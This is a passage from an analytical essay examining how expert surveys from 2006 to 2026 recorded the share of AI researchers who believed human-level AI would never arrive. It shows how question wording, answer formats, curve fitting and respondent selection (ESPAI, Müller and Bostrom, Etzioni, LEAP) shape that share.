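The analysis may have left out some people who thought human-level AI would never arrive. Of 524 people who responded, the researchers excluded 214 who had not answered the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities or dates were inconsistent, and 2 who had typed unintelligible text instead of numbers. A respondent who believed "never" but could not find a way to say so might have skipped the forecasting questions. Others may have skipped them because the survey covered many other topics, or may not have seen them because a technical error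 left some questions out of part of the first mailing. The 214 missing responses are therefore weak evidence of how many people believed "never", though the number could be large.

### ESPAI and a ceiling for 2022

ESPAI has influenced how people describe expert opinion more than any other survey in the table. In 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at the previous year's NIPS and ICML, which Zhang and colleagues later used too, and 352 replied (21 percent). In 2022 the team again surveyed authors from these conferences and got 738 replies (17 percent). In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, which raised replies to 2,778, although the response rate fell to 15 percent.

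AI Impacts lists smaller numbers for the last two rounds, 461 and 1,714, each 62 percent of that round's total. These are presumably the people who answered the questions about HLMI. Even fewer people could have typed "never", because only those given the fixed-probabilities question had a box for entering a number of years.

All three rounds asked respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Under these instructions, someone who thinks that society will ban human-level AI, or that companies will find it too expensive to introduce, has no reason to answer "never". Only people who think that it can't be built, or that it can't do the work more cheaply than humans, should give that answer.

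The team doesn't appear to have published how many people answered "never". Some respondents typed it in 2023, but the team reports only the dates and curves it calculated after replacing those answers with a number.

A chart of the 2022 results puts an upper limit on the share of experts who answered "never". Max Roser, of the statistics website Our World in Data, plotted the year in which each of 356 experts thought there would be a 50 percent chance of human-level AI. He writes in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* that half gave a date before 2061 and 90 percent gave a date within the next 100 years. The other 10 percent, about 36 people, either gave a date after about 2122 or thought it would never happen, so at most 10 percent answered "never". Roser says that "a few" believed it would never come.

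This limit applies only to the 50 percent level, and the share at the 90 percent level could be much higher. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were four times as likely to answer "never" at 90 percent as at 50 percent.

The chart may also include people who were asked the fixed-years question. If so, their 50 percent dates must come from fitted curves that always reach 50 percent eventually, so these people could not have counted as "never" whatever they believed. If they made up half of the 356 respondents, all 36 late or "never" answers could have come from the other 178, and the ceiling on the "never" share among respondents who could give that answer would be 20 percent instead of 10.

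Even 20 percent is only half the Dartmouth share. The 2022 chart is therefore fairly good evidence that machine learning researchers that year were less likely to rule out ESPAI's version of human-level AI than the Dartmouth audience was to rule out simulating every aspect of human intelligence. It can't show whether the difference is due to the people surveyed or the question they were asked.

### Since 2023

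No survey from 2024 to December 2026 seems to have offered AI researchers "never" as an answer about the arrival of human-level AI. There appear to be no published results from an ESPAI round after 2023. The 2026 LEAP question ended at 2100, so it did not separate "never" from "late". The two recent surveys that did, by Dreksler and colleagues and by Caviola and Saad, were about machines with subjective experience. The most recent "never" shares for human-level AI therefore date from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT.

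More than three quarters of respondents to a 2025 survey believed that making existing AI systems larger would not be enough to achieve AGI, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. This was a judgment about one method, so it can't be compared with the share of experts who answered "never" in earlier surveys. More than 60 percent thought that human-level reasoning would require a mixture of neural networks and symbolic AI, in which programmers encode logical rules directly. People who hold that view may well expect AGI once someone finds the right mixture.

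The 2006 question seems not to have been asked again. AI Impacts prints the wording of most of the surveys up to 2016, and only the entry for AI@50 mentions every aspect of human intelligence. The later surveys in the table ask about tasks, professions or AGI. The Winter Intelligence form is the closest to the 2006 question in scope because it required creativity, common sense and social skills. But it asked whether a machine could take over a person's cognitive work, which a machine could do without sharing every feature of the person's mind.

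## How the description of the machine changes the answer

Pollsters have described the machine in at least nine ways since 2006, and some of those machines would be much harder to build than others.

| Survey | What the machine must do | How well |
|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | Not stated |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Well enough to substitute for humans |
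| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13; Walsh, 2017 | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human |
| Etzioni's poll, 2016 | Practically every field, including creativity and social skills | Much smarter than the best human brains |
| ESPAI, 2016 to 2023 (HLMI) | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| ESPAI, 2016 to 2023 (full automation of labor) | Every occupation | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
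| Stockholm and Prague conferences, 2018 | 50, 90 or 99% of paid tasks | At least as well as a typical human |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median paid human |
| LEAP, 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | Better than strong professionals, at up to five times the cost |

ESPAI's definition of HLMI is stricter than the one Müller and Bostrom used in 2012–13. Their machine has to do most professions as well as a typical person, while ESPAI's has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Any machine that met ESPAI's definition would also meet Müller and Bostrom's, so a consistent person must think ESPAI's machine is at least as likely never to exist. The change in definition therefore can't explain any fall in the "never" share between those two surveys. An easier definition could only help explain the earlier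 fall, from 2006 to 2012–13.

It is harder to say whether ESPAI's definition is more demanding than the Dartmouth question's. A machine could do every task better and more cheaply than people, as ESPAI requires, without having every feature of a human mind. But a perfect simulation of a human mind would not meet ESPAI's definition if it only matched people or cost more than their wages.

Müller and Bostrom avoided "human-level intelligence" in their definition partly because they thought the notion was elusive and "generates resistance". They also left out "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because respondents might associate those terms with particular groups. These choices could have prevented some "never" answers from people who objected only to the vocabulary. But the Winter Intelligence form had used "human-level" the year before, and its "never" shares were similar,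 so the phrase probably made little difference, at least to people who attend conferences on the subject.

Müller and Bostrom's own wording caused some trouble too. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also later thought that they should have explained "most professions", which could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

### Strictness makes less difference than it should

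Researchers don't seem to pay close attention to how strict a definition is. In 2017, Walsh's AI experts gave Müller and Bostrom's machine a 50 percent chance of existing by 2061. ESPAI's respondents had given the same year in 2016 for a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2019, the new respondents in *Forecasting AI Progress* gave 2060 for a machine that does over 90 percent of tasks. The surveys used different groups and different methods of calculating the dates, so some of this agreement may be luck. But it's also plausible that people who read a single definition in a short survey forecast human-level AI in general, regardless of the definition.

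People do notice the differences when they see several definitions together. In the 2018 survey, the "never" share was six points higher for AI that can do 99 percent of paid tasks than for AI that can do 50 percent. This is the most direct measurement of how a more demanding definition affects the share, but the effect is small. The Dartmouth share is 16 points above the highest later figure for AI researchers. The last 1 percent of tasks might account for the rest of the gap, if it includes whatever people think machines will never do. Otherwise, either the Dartmouth voters took "every aspect of human intelligence" to mean something other than a longer list of tasks, or the difference comes from who voted and which answers they could choose.

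### Every task and every occupation

ESPAI is the clearest evidence that two descriptions of almost the same event can produce very different forecasts. The team asked about HLMI and also about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks. Once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Respondents nevertheless put FAOL much later than HLMI.

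| ESPAI round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, the expected wait was 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore made the date 69 years later. That is about five times as far as the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was launched. The direction in which opinion seems to have moved also depends on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

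Either date on its own gives a misleading impression. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists the HLMI date of 2047 first among its key findings on when AGI will arrive.

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap between answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). If the two are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the way the question is presented changes people's answers. But participants may also see the two events as less closely connected than the researchers do, or other differences between the questions may have mattered. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople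 and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and forecast when that would happen.

That last step probably matters a great deal. Someone who has just decided that machines won't replace priests or kindergarten teachers until 2150 can't consistently say that machines will be able to do every job by 2050. People asked about HLMI weren't reminded of the hardest cases. If this explains the difference, the FAOL answers may be more carefully considered, although respondents might also have focused on a single occupation and overestimated how long it would take to automate.

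The gap measures how wording affects the dates respondents give, not how many of them answer "never". Those answers still affect the date, because the team averages the respondents' curves, and someone who answers "never" adds almost nothing to the average in any year. If a fifth of a group answered "never" at every probability level, the other four fifths would have to average 62.5 percent before the group's curve reached 50 percent. More "never" answers about FAOL would therefore push its date back. There is some reason to expect more of them, since nobody told these respondents to rule out a catastrophe that ends research. But the same gap could appear if everyone were certain that FAOL would come and expected it to take longer.

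The team has posted its anonymized data. If the files still contain the original text of the answers, someone could count how many people typed "never" for each question.

### Etzioni's poll about superintelligence

The 25 percent at the top of the later range comes from a question about a machine far beyond human level. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Oren Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Eighty (41 percent) replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

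| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "In the next 10 years" | 0 | 0% |
| "In the next 10-25 years" | 6 | 7.5% |
| "In more than 25 years" | 54 | 67.5% |
| "Never." | 20 | 25% |

Some accounts of this poll also use the phrase "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which was not one of the answers. Dafoe and Russell explain that it was Etzioni's description of "more than 25 years". BioEdge, for example, reported that 92 percent of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. That figure includes both the 67.5 percent who chose "more than 25 years" and the 25 percent who chose "never". Russell chose "more than 25 years", but he did not accept that this put superintelligence too far away to worry about.

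The third answer covers any date from 2042 onward. Carmichael (2016) writes in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* that many respondents would have said "several centuries from now" if they could have. Some of the "never" answers may therefore mean "very late".

The definition of superintelligence also requires more than human-level AI, which gave the Fellows more to doubt. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that HLMI existed and to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within the next 30 years. The average answer was 62 percent. Among the highly cited researchers, who were probably the most similar to AAAI Fellows, the median was 50 percent. The median answer to a similar question in the 2016 ESPAI was also 50 percent. Some of this doubt was about whether 30 years would be long enough, but some respondents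 may have thought that machines would stop at roughly human level. A Fellow who thought so should have answered "never" to Etzioni despite expecting human-level AI.

The 25 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of these 80 people who would have said "never" about a machine that could do intellectual work as well as a typical person. Walsh thought Etzioni's results looked similar to Müller and Bostrom's if "never" in Etzioni's poll (25 percent) corresponds to "never" at their 90 percent level (16.5 percent). The difference is within the margin of error. But Walsh warned against drawing many conclusions from so few answers to a rather ambiguous question.

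Etzioni's poll of the Fellows and the Dartmouth poll both offered a few periods of time and a "never" option, and neither mentioned probabilities. The two groups overlapped a little, since Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig replied to Etzioni and were also on the programme at AI@50. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which would seem harder to build than the machine in the Dartmouth question because it has to surpass the best human brains instead of simulating ordinary ones. Yet 25 percent of the Fellows answered "never", compared with 41 percent of the Dartmouth voters, a difference of 16 points with a margin of error of 13. Difficulty alone would have produced the opposite result. Either the groups had different opinions, because of who was polled or the ten years between the polls, or the Dartmouth wording raised a doubt that Etzioni's did not.

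### Machines with experiences

Consciousness is the most obvious source of such a doubt. Etzioni's definition is about how smart a machine is, while "every aspect of human intelligence" could be read to include feelings. If AI researchers are more doubtful about conscious machines than about capable ones, more of them should answer "never" when a question brings consciousness to mind.

The survey by Dreksler and colleagues provides a rough test. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. They drew their researchers from the same five conferences and journal as the 2023 ESPAI, and contacted them about seven months after that survey. On average, the researchers gave a 29 percent chance that AI systems would never have subjective experience. The "never" answers from 2011 and from 2012–13 imply an average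 of at most 19 percent for the human-level machines described in those surveys. So researchers appear to have been at least ten points more doubtful about subjective experience, even though AI had improved enormously between the surveys.

This comparison has several weaknesses. Dreksler and colleagues asked for the probability directly, while the earlier averages are ranges inferred from ticked boxes and written answers. Only 6 percent of the invited researchers took part. The high average also doesn't show how many researchers thought "never" was more likely than not. Since the median was just 10 percent, it could have been anywhere from none to half of them.

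Most of the researchers' doubt was about whether an AI system would ever have subjective experience. Those asked about fixed dates gave an average chance of 61 percent that it would happen by 2100. The average for never was 29 percent, which leaves only about 10 percent for it happening after 2100.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI could match human performance on various tasks without subjective experience. There was no task for which most researchers thought experience was necessary, but most of the public thought AI would need it to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. A researcher who thinks performance doesn't require experience can be sure that no machine will ever feel anything and still expect machines to do every job. That researcher should give a date in ESPAI but could easily have voted "never" at Dartmouth. A layperson with the same doubt about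 feelings might answer "never" to both questions, which matters if many of the Dartmouth voters were not experts.

People may also expect that conscious machines will never exist because nobody will choose to build them. In Caviola and Saad's survey, this possibility made up well over half of the implied chance that such machines never exist. Of the researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues, 17 percent agreed that developers should never build such systems. There is less reason to expect companies to refuse to build a machine that merely does people's work more cheaply.

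Dreksler and colleagues warn that respondents may be more sceptical about machine consciousness when its definition emphasizes pleasure and pain. The Dartmouth question mentioned neither, nor consciousness itself, so it presumably had a weaker effect than a question about subjective experience would have. It probably still raised the "never" share somewhat, because "every aspect" could be taken to include consciousness, but nobody has measured by how much. A pollster could do so by giving half of a group the Dartmouth wording and the other half ESPAI's, with the same answer options.

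### A question about methods

Some recent headlines about sceptical experts come from a question about one route to AGI, not about whether AGI will ever exist. AAAI (2025) published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, along with a survey of the AI community. In the survey, 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. RTInsights reported this figure as more than three quarters.

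Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that scaling will be enough for AGI, and an 80 percent chance that some new method will succeed if it isn't, should answer "very unlikely" when asked about scaling. But they would put the overall chance of AGI at 82 percent (10 + 90 × 0.8). A respondent who thinks AGI is impossible could give the same answer, and the survey result doesn't distinguish between the two. Respondents who answer "unlikely" also aren't saying that scaling will never be enough.

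The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the result in another way by mentioning only language models, when the question covered all current approaches. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so the question did not cover approaches that researchers have developed since.

The 76 percent may represent fewer people than it seems. The survey had 475 respondents, two thirds of them from academia, but they could choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31 percent answered the questions on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76 percent would be about 110 people.

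The AAAI report itself is not pessimistic about human-level AI in the long run. Its chapter on embodied AI, where machines have long lagged behind people, says that nobody can yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but that "there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles" to doing so.

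## How the answer options change the share

Pollsters have used five types of questionnaire to ask whether human-level AI will ever arrive. If a researcher thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it will, the remaining 30 percent doubt would be recorded differently on each.

| Form | Surveys | How a 30 percent probability of never appears |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among date ranges, with "never" last | AI@50, 2006; Etzioni, 2016 | As a date or as "never", depending on how the researcher reads the question |
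| A "never" box at 10, 50 and 90% | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | As one tick, at 90% |
| A blank box for years at 10, 50 and 90% | ESPAI, half of respondents | As a typed "never", a huge number or a gap at 90% |
| Blank boxes for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years | ESPAI, the other half | Not at all, since a late arrival would look the same |
| The chance before a fixed date | LEAP, 2026 | As part of whatever is left over from 100% |

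### One choice among dates

The Dartmouth voters and Etzioni's respondents each gave a single answer, although AI Impacts thinks Etzioni's respondents may have typed in numbers that he grouped afterwards.

Voters can choose "never" with very different amounts of doubt, depending on how they interpret the question. Those who give the date by which human-level AI becomes more likely than not will choose "never" only if they think there is more than a 50 percent chance that it won't arrive. For those who pick the likeliest answer, just over 20 percent can be enough in the Dartmouth poll, if they split the remaining probability evenly among its four date ranges. Etzioni's survey had only three date ranges, so the minimum there is just over 25 percent. A pollster could therefore raise the "never" share by dividing the dates more finely. But voters who took the Dartmouth organizers' phrase "the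 earliest" literally would choose "never" only if they were almost certain that machines couldn't reach human-level intelligence.

### A "never" box at each probability level

Müller and Bostrom removed much of this ambiguity by giving their 170 respondents a "never" box at each of three probability levels.

| Chance that HLMI exists | Ticked "never" | Share | What a consistent tick means |
|---|---|---|---|
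| 10% | 2 | 1.2% | Probability of never above 90% |
| 50% | 7 | 4.1% | Probability of never above 50% |
| 90% | 28 | 16.5% | Probability of never above 10% |

The 50 percent level is the closest match to the Dartmouth question, because someone who has to give a single date will most naturally give the one by which they expect the machine to exist. By that measure, the "never" share fell by about 37 points, to a tenth of its 2006 level. With the 16.5 percent figure, it fell by only about 24 points, to two fifths of its 2006 level. But 21 of the 28 people counted in the 16.5 percent gave a year for a 50 percent chance. They thought HLMI was more likely than not to arrive, so most of them would probably have chosen a date at Dartmouth.

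The comparison is inexact because it depends on how the Dartmouth voters read the question. If they chose the answer they thought most likely, the comparable figure is between 4.1 and 16.5 percent. If they took "the earliest" literally, it is closer to 1.2 percent.

The answer options can't explain the whole fall if Müller and Bostrom's respondents were consistent. The 142 people who gave no "never" answers thought the probability that human-level AI will never arrive was 10 percent or less, which is too low for a "never" vote on any of these readings. So at most 16.5 percent of the respondents would have answered "never" about the same machine on the Dartmouth form.

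Others might have used "never" at Dartmouth to mean "very late". The years people gave for a 50 percent chance had a mean of 2081 and a standard deviation of 153 years, so at most 19 people can have picked a year after 2500 (by Cantelli's inequality). Adding all 19 to the 28 who said "never" gives 47 of 170, or 28 percent, still 13 points below the Dartmouth share. Those 13 points must come from differences in the machine described, the people asked or their beliefs.

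The range of about 4 to 18 percent for the average probability of never comes from the same counts.

| Levels at which they ticked "never" | People | Lowest probability of never | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 0% | 10% |
| 90% only | 21 | 10% | 50% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | 50% | 90% |
| All three | 2 | 90% | 100% |

If everyone is at the bottom of their range, the average is (142 × 0 + 21 × 10 + 5 × 50 + 2 × 90) / 170, or 3.8 percent. If everyone is at the top, it is (142 × 10 + 21 × 50 + 5 × 90 + 2 × 100) / 170, or 18.4 percent. Much of this uncertainty comes from the 142 people who ticked nothing. If there had been a fourth box for a 99 percent chance, and all 142 had left it empty too, the upper limit would have been 11 percent.

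Some respondents may have answered inconsistently. Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to get people thinking before they gave dates. One option was "No method will ever contribute to this aim", and 17.8 percent ticked it, or about 30 people. Taken literally, that rules HLMI out. Yet only two people ticked "never" at the 10 percent level, so at least 28 of those who had dismissed every method either named a year or skipped the question. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough. The figure could also be a misprint, since the same table gives 2.6 percent for Bayesian nets, which isn't a whole number of people out of 170. If the figure is correct, the same group gave four "never" shares for HLMI, ranging from 1.2 to 17.8 percent.

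Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so their median date of 2075 for a 90 percent chance is based on at most 142 people. Counting the other 28 people, who answered "never", as later than any year would move the median from halfway to about 60 percent of the way up the list of years, and the date would probably be later. At the 50 percent level, including the "never" answers would hardly change the median because only seven people chose that option.

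### A blank box for years

In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents were asked for the number of years until the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 90 percent. Anyone who thought it never would could type "never", type a very large number, leave the box empty, or explain this in an optional comment field.

In 2022, Grace and colleagues replaced "never" and "infinity" with the largest number of years that anyone else had given. In 2023, they used 100,000,000 years instead. In their account of the 2016 round, they explain how they fitted curves to the answers but give no rule for "never", so it is unclear how they treated it.

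The team dropped any answer with an empty box. In 2023 they dropped 568 incomplete answers and another 95 that contained no numeric year, out of about 17,800 answers on HLMI, occupations and individual tasks. This is less than 4 percent, but it could include doubters who filled in the boxes for 10 and 50 percent and left the last one blank.

The count of people who typed "never" about HLMI is missing, but we can work it out from the average answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and listed the mean and median answers before any curve fitting. The group that gave years had 875 people.

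| Chance of HLMI | Median answer | Mean answer | Mean × 875 | Implied "never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 41.2 years | 36,000 years | 0 |
| 50% | 20 years | 1,310 years | 1.1 million years | 0 |
| 90% | 50 years | 457,000 years | 400 million years | 4 |

At the 90 percent level, the answers add up to almost exactly four times 100,000,000 years, so very likely four people typed "never" and Adamczewski used the team's coding. At the other two levels, the total is too small to include a single "never". The 2023 share was therefore about 0.5 percent at the 90 percent level and zero at the 50 percent level.

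The same calculation for full automation of labor gives two, three and four "never" answers at the three levels, out of about 390 people. That is too few typed answers to explain the 69-year gap between the two dates.

These shares are far smaller than Müller and Bostrom's 16.5 percent, even though the machine ESPAI describes is harder to build. The lack of a "never" box in ESPAI may partly explain the difference. People at the 2011 Winter Intelligence conference also had to write in "never", but their instructions invited them to, and 14 percent did.

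In 2023, according to Adamczewski's figures, at least 85 percent of respondents gave 100 years or less for a 90 percent chance of HLMI, so they can't consistently have thought that the chance would never get that high. With a "never" box, the share at the 90 percent level would therefore have been between 0.5 and 15 percent. Even the top of this range is slightly below Müller and Bostrom's figure, although the people whose answers the team dropped could add a few points. Measuring the effect of the box would require offering it to a random half of the respondents, which nobody seems to have done.

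### Curves that always reach 100 percent

The headline dates from ESPAI contain even less information about "never" than the raw answers. Each date is the year when the average of the fitted gamma curves reaches 50 percent, according to AI Impacts' summary of the 2022 results.

A respondent might answer 30 years for a 10 percent chance, 100 years for 50 percent and "never" for 90 percent. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. The team chooses the curve with the smallest squared errors, which in this case passes through the answers for 10 and 50 percent. That curve reaches 90 percent after about 240 years and 99 percent after a little over 400.

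At 100,000,000 years the curve is at practically 100 percent, while the coded answer was 90 percent. The 10-point gap is small enough that this curve is still the best fit, but those 10 points were all the doubt the respondent expressed. Coding "never" as 1,000 years would produce the same curve, which helps explain why the team found that the size of the number made no difference.

Curve fitting preserves stronger doubt better. If the same person had also typed "never" at the 50 percent level, the best-fitting curve would be almost flat and would reach only about 12 percent after a century. The four people who typed "never" about HLMI in 2023 did so only at the 90 percent level, which is the kind of doubt that the fitting removes.

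Adamczewski found that many of the badly fitting curves in the 2023 data matched two answers and missed the third, which was always the one for 10 or 90 percent. When he tried more flexible curves that pass through all three answers, the overall forecast barely changed, so the gamma curve doesn't seem to distort the headline dates much. But any ordinary probability distribution over dates, however flexible, adds up to 100 percent, which leaves no probability for "never."

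To allow for "never", the team could use *F(t) = c × G(t)*, where *G* is an ordinary curve that rises to 100 percent and *c* is the respondent's estimate of the chance that HLMI ever arrives. Three answers aren't enough to determine *c*. In the example, any value from just above 50 percent to just below 90 percent would fit. The team would have to ask respondents for *c* directly, as Dreksler and colleagues did for subjective experience.

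Doubt about full automation of labor appears in the averaged forecast as a very late date. Using the original team's method, Adamczewski calculated that the 2023 forecast reaches 80 percent in 2110 for HLMI and in 2843 for full automation. By 2500, most respondents' curves for full automation are near 100 percent, but a significant minority's are still low enough to hold down the average. Some of that minority may think full automation will never happen, and others may expect it to take many centuries.

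### Asking for chances instead of years

The other half of ESPAI's respondents gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The last period should have been 50 years, as in the other questions, but the team used 40 by mistake in 2016 and kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

These answers give only an upper limit on the probability of "never". In 2023, respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 54.6 percent within 40 years, so the average probability of "never" was at most 45.4 percent. They gave full automation of labor an average chance of 24.7 percent within 50 years, which leaves at most 75.3 percent for "never". At least 15 percent of respondents gave full automation no chance within 50 years, but it is impossible to tell how many would have said the same about 500 years.

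People also sound more doubtful when asked how likely HLMI is within a set number of years than when asked for the year it will reach a set probability. In 2023, asking for the probability doubled the estimated wait for HLMI from 17 to 34 years. In the raw answers, half of the people asked for a year expected a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 20 years, but the others gave a median chance of only 30 percent for the same period. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answer for a 50 percent chance was 40 years, while people asked about 40 years gave a median chance of 30 percent.

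In ESPAI, people asked "how likely", who could not answer "never", sounded more doubtful than people asked "how many years until". Grace and colleagues note that earlier research on forecasting had found such differences but gave no clear guidance about which form is more accurate. One possible reason for the gap is that "how many years until" encourages people to imagine the machine arriving, while "how likely" reminds them that it might not. If so, the "never" counts at separate probability levels may be too low, because they all come from forms that asked for years.

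### A deadline of 2100

In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. So did the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of accurate predictions). The deadline is more than 70 years away, compared with 40 years in ESPAI, so there is less room for AGI to arrive after it. But the other 20 percent still includes the chance that AGI arrives after 2100, or arrives earlier without convincing most panelists, as well as the chance that it never arrives.

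The leftover 20 percent is also not a strict upper limit on an expert's probability of never, because the panel could agree that AGI exists when it doesn't. Let *a* be the chance that AGI exists before 2100, *t* the chance that most panelists agree if it does, and *f* the chance that they agree if it doesn't. A consistent expert then answers *a × t + (1 − a) × f*. An expert with *a* = 85 percent, *t* = 92 percent and *f* = 12 percent should answer 80 percent, and so should one with *a* = 75 percent, *t* = 98 percent and *f* = 26 percent. The second expert sees a 25 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100, so their probability of never could be above 20 percent.

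Panelists could disagree about whether AI meets the institute's definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. A panelist could believe AI has done this in all but one occupation and still conclude that it doesn't meet the definition.

The date from the same question also leaves out the experts' doubt that the panel will agree before 2100. The institute asked them to assume that it will and to say when, and the median answer was 2050. Combined with the 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100, this gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by about 2057, although calculations with medians are only approximate.

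In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) had already criticized asking panelists what the panel will say. The criticism was of an earlier LEAP question, which gave panelists three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each as the best match for reality. The institute then reported the average prediction for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability of that scenario.

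Bouchard pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose a scenario should give the same answer as someone who is 99 percent sure. Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. Panelists who expected very little had no answer that fit their view, much like an ESPAI respondent who wants to say "never".

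Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that "best matching" allowed for progress slower than the slow scenario, and agreed that the report should include that phrase with the results. He defended asking about the panel's future judgment, saying this lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. He also noted that forum posts by people at the institute do not represent its official positions. But the institute changed its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

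The 2026 AGI question asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so it avoids confusing shares with probabilities. The answer still depends on what the panel will think, and Murphy's reply suggests that panelists can differ widely. Some believed that the slow scenario for 2030 had already come true in 2025, while Bouchard thought it described something close to AGI.

Murphy's defence is reasonable for questions about 2030, when the institute can compare the forecasts with the panel's verdict. It is much weaker for a deadline of 2100, which few of today's panelists will live to see. No one can ever confirm a forecast of "never", so an institute that designs its survey around scoring has little reason to ask for one. The institute could still ask panelists directly for the chance that AGI never arrives, and leave that answer unscored.

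## How the choice of respondents changes the share

The voters at Dartmouth were researchers, students and a few theoreticians attending a conference. From 2009 to 2012, most pollsters surveyed people attending meetings on general AI. In 2013, Müller and Bostrom also surveyed highly cited AI researchers and members of a Greek AI association. Since 2016, the largest surveys have gone to researchers who published at machine learning conferences. Each change of group could have moved the "never" share even if no researcher changed their mind.

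| Survey | Who could answer | How they answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Conference audience | Live vote | Not known |
| AGI-09, 2009 | People at an AGI conference | On paper, not anonymously | Not known |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | People at a conference on the impact of AGI | On paper | 41% |
| AGI-11, 2011 | People registered for an AGI conference | By email | Under 30% |
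| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Participants in three conferences, Greek AI researchers, highly cited AI authors | Online, by invitation | 31% |
| ESPAI, 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | Online, by invitation | 21% |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | Online, by invitation | 20% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | Online, by invitation | 17% |
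| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in a journal | Online, by invitation | 15% |

### Who joins the field

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes how career choice could skew surveys of AI experts. A person's view of AI depends partly on what they know about it and partly on other things, such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic AI researchers are more likely to choose AGI, so a survey of AGI researchers reaches people who were unusually hopeful before they became experts. Someone who was sure as a student that general AI could not be built would probably have chosen another career, and so would be missing from a survey taken at an AGI conference.

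In a collection of public predictions analyzed by AI Impacts, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI, and AI researchers expected it several decades sooner than other people. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers at about 5 years among the most optimistic members of each group, and at least 60 years among the least optimistic. So the choice of group matters most among the least optimistic respondents, who include those who answer "never".

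AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* suggests two other explanations for the gap. AGI researchers may be better informed, or they may underestimate how long their own project will take, as people usually do. Such an underestimate would make their dates too early, but it wouldn't obviously lead someone who would otherwise answer "never" to give a date.

It is also unclear whether people outside AI are more doubtful. According to AI Impacts' list of surveys, 548 non-experts in Walsh's 2017 survey gave a median date of 2039 for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, 22 years earlier than the AI experts did. If the students at Dartmouth were like Walsh's non-experts, they probably lowered the "never" share.

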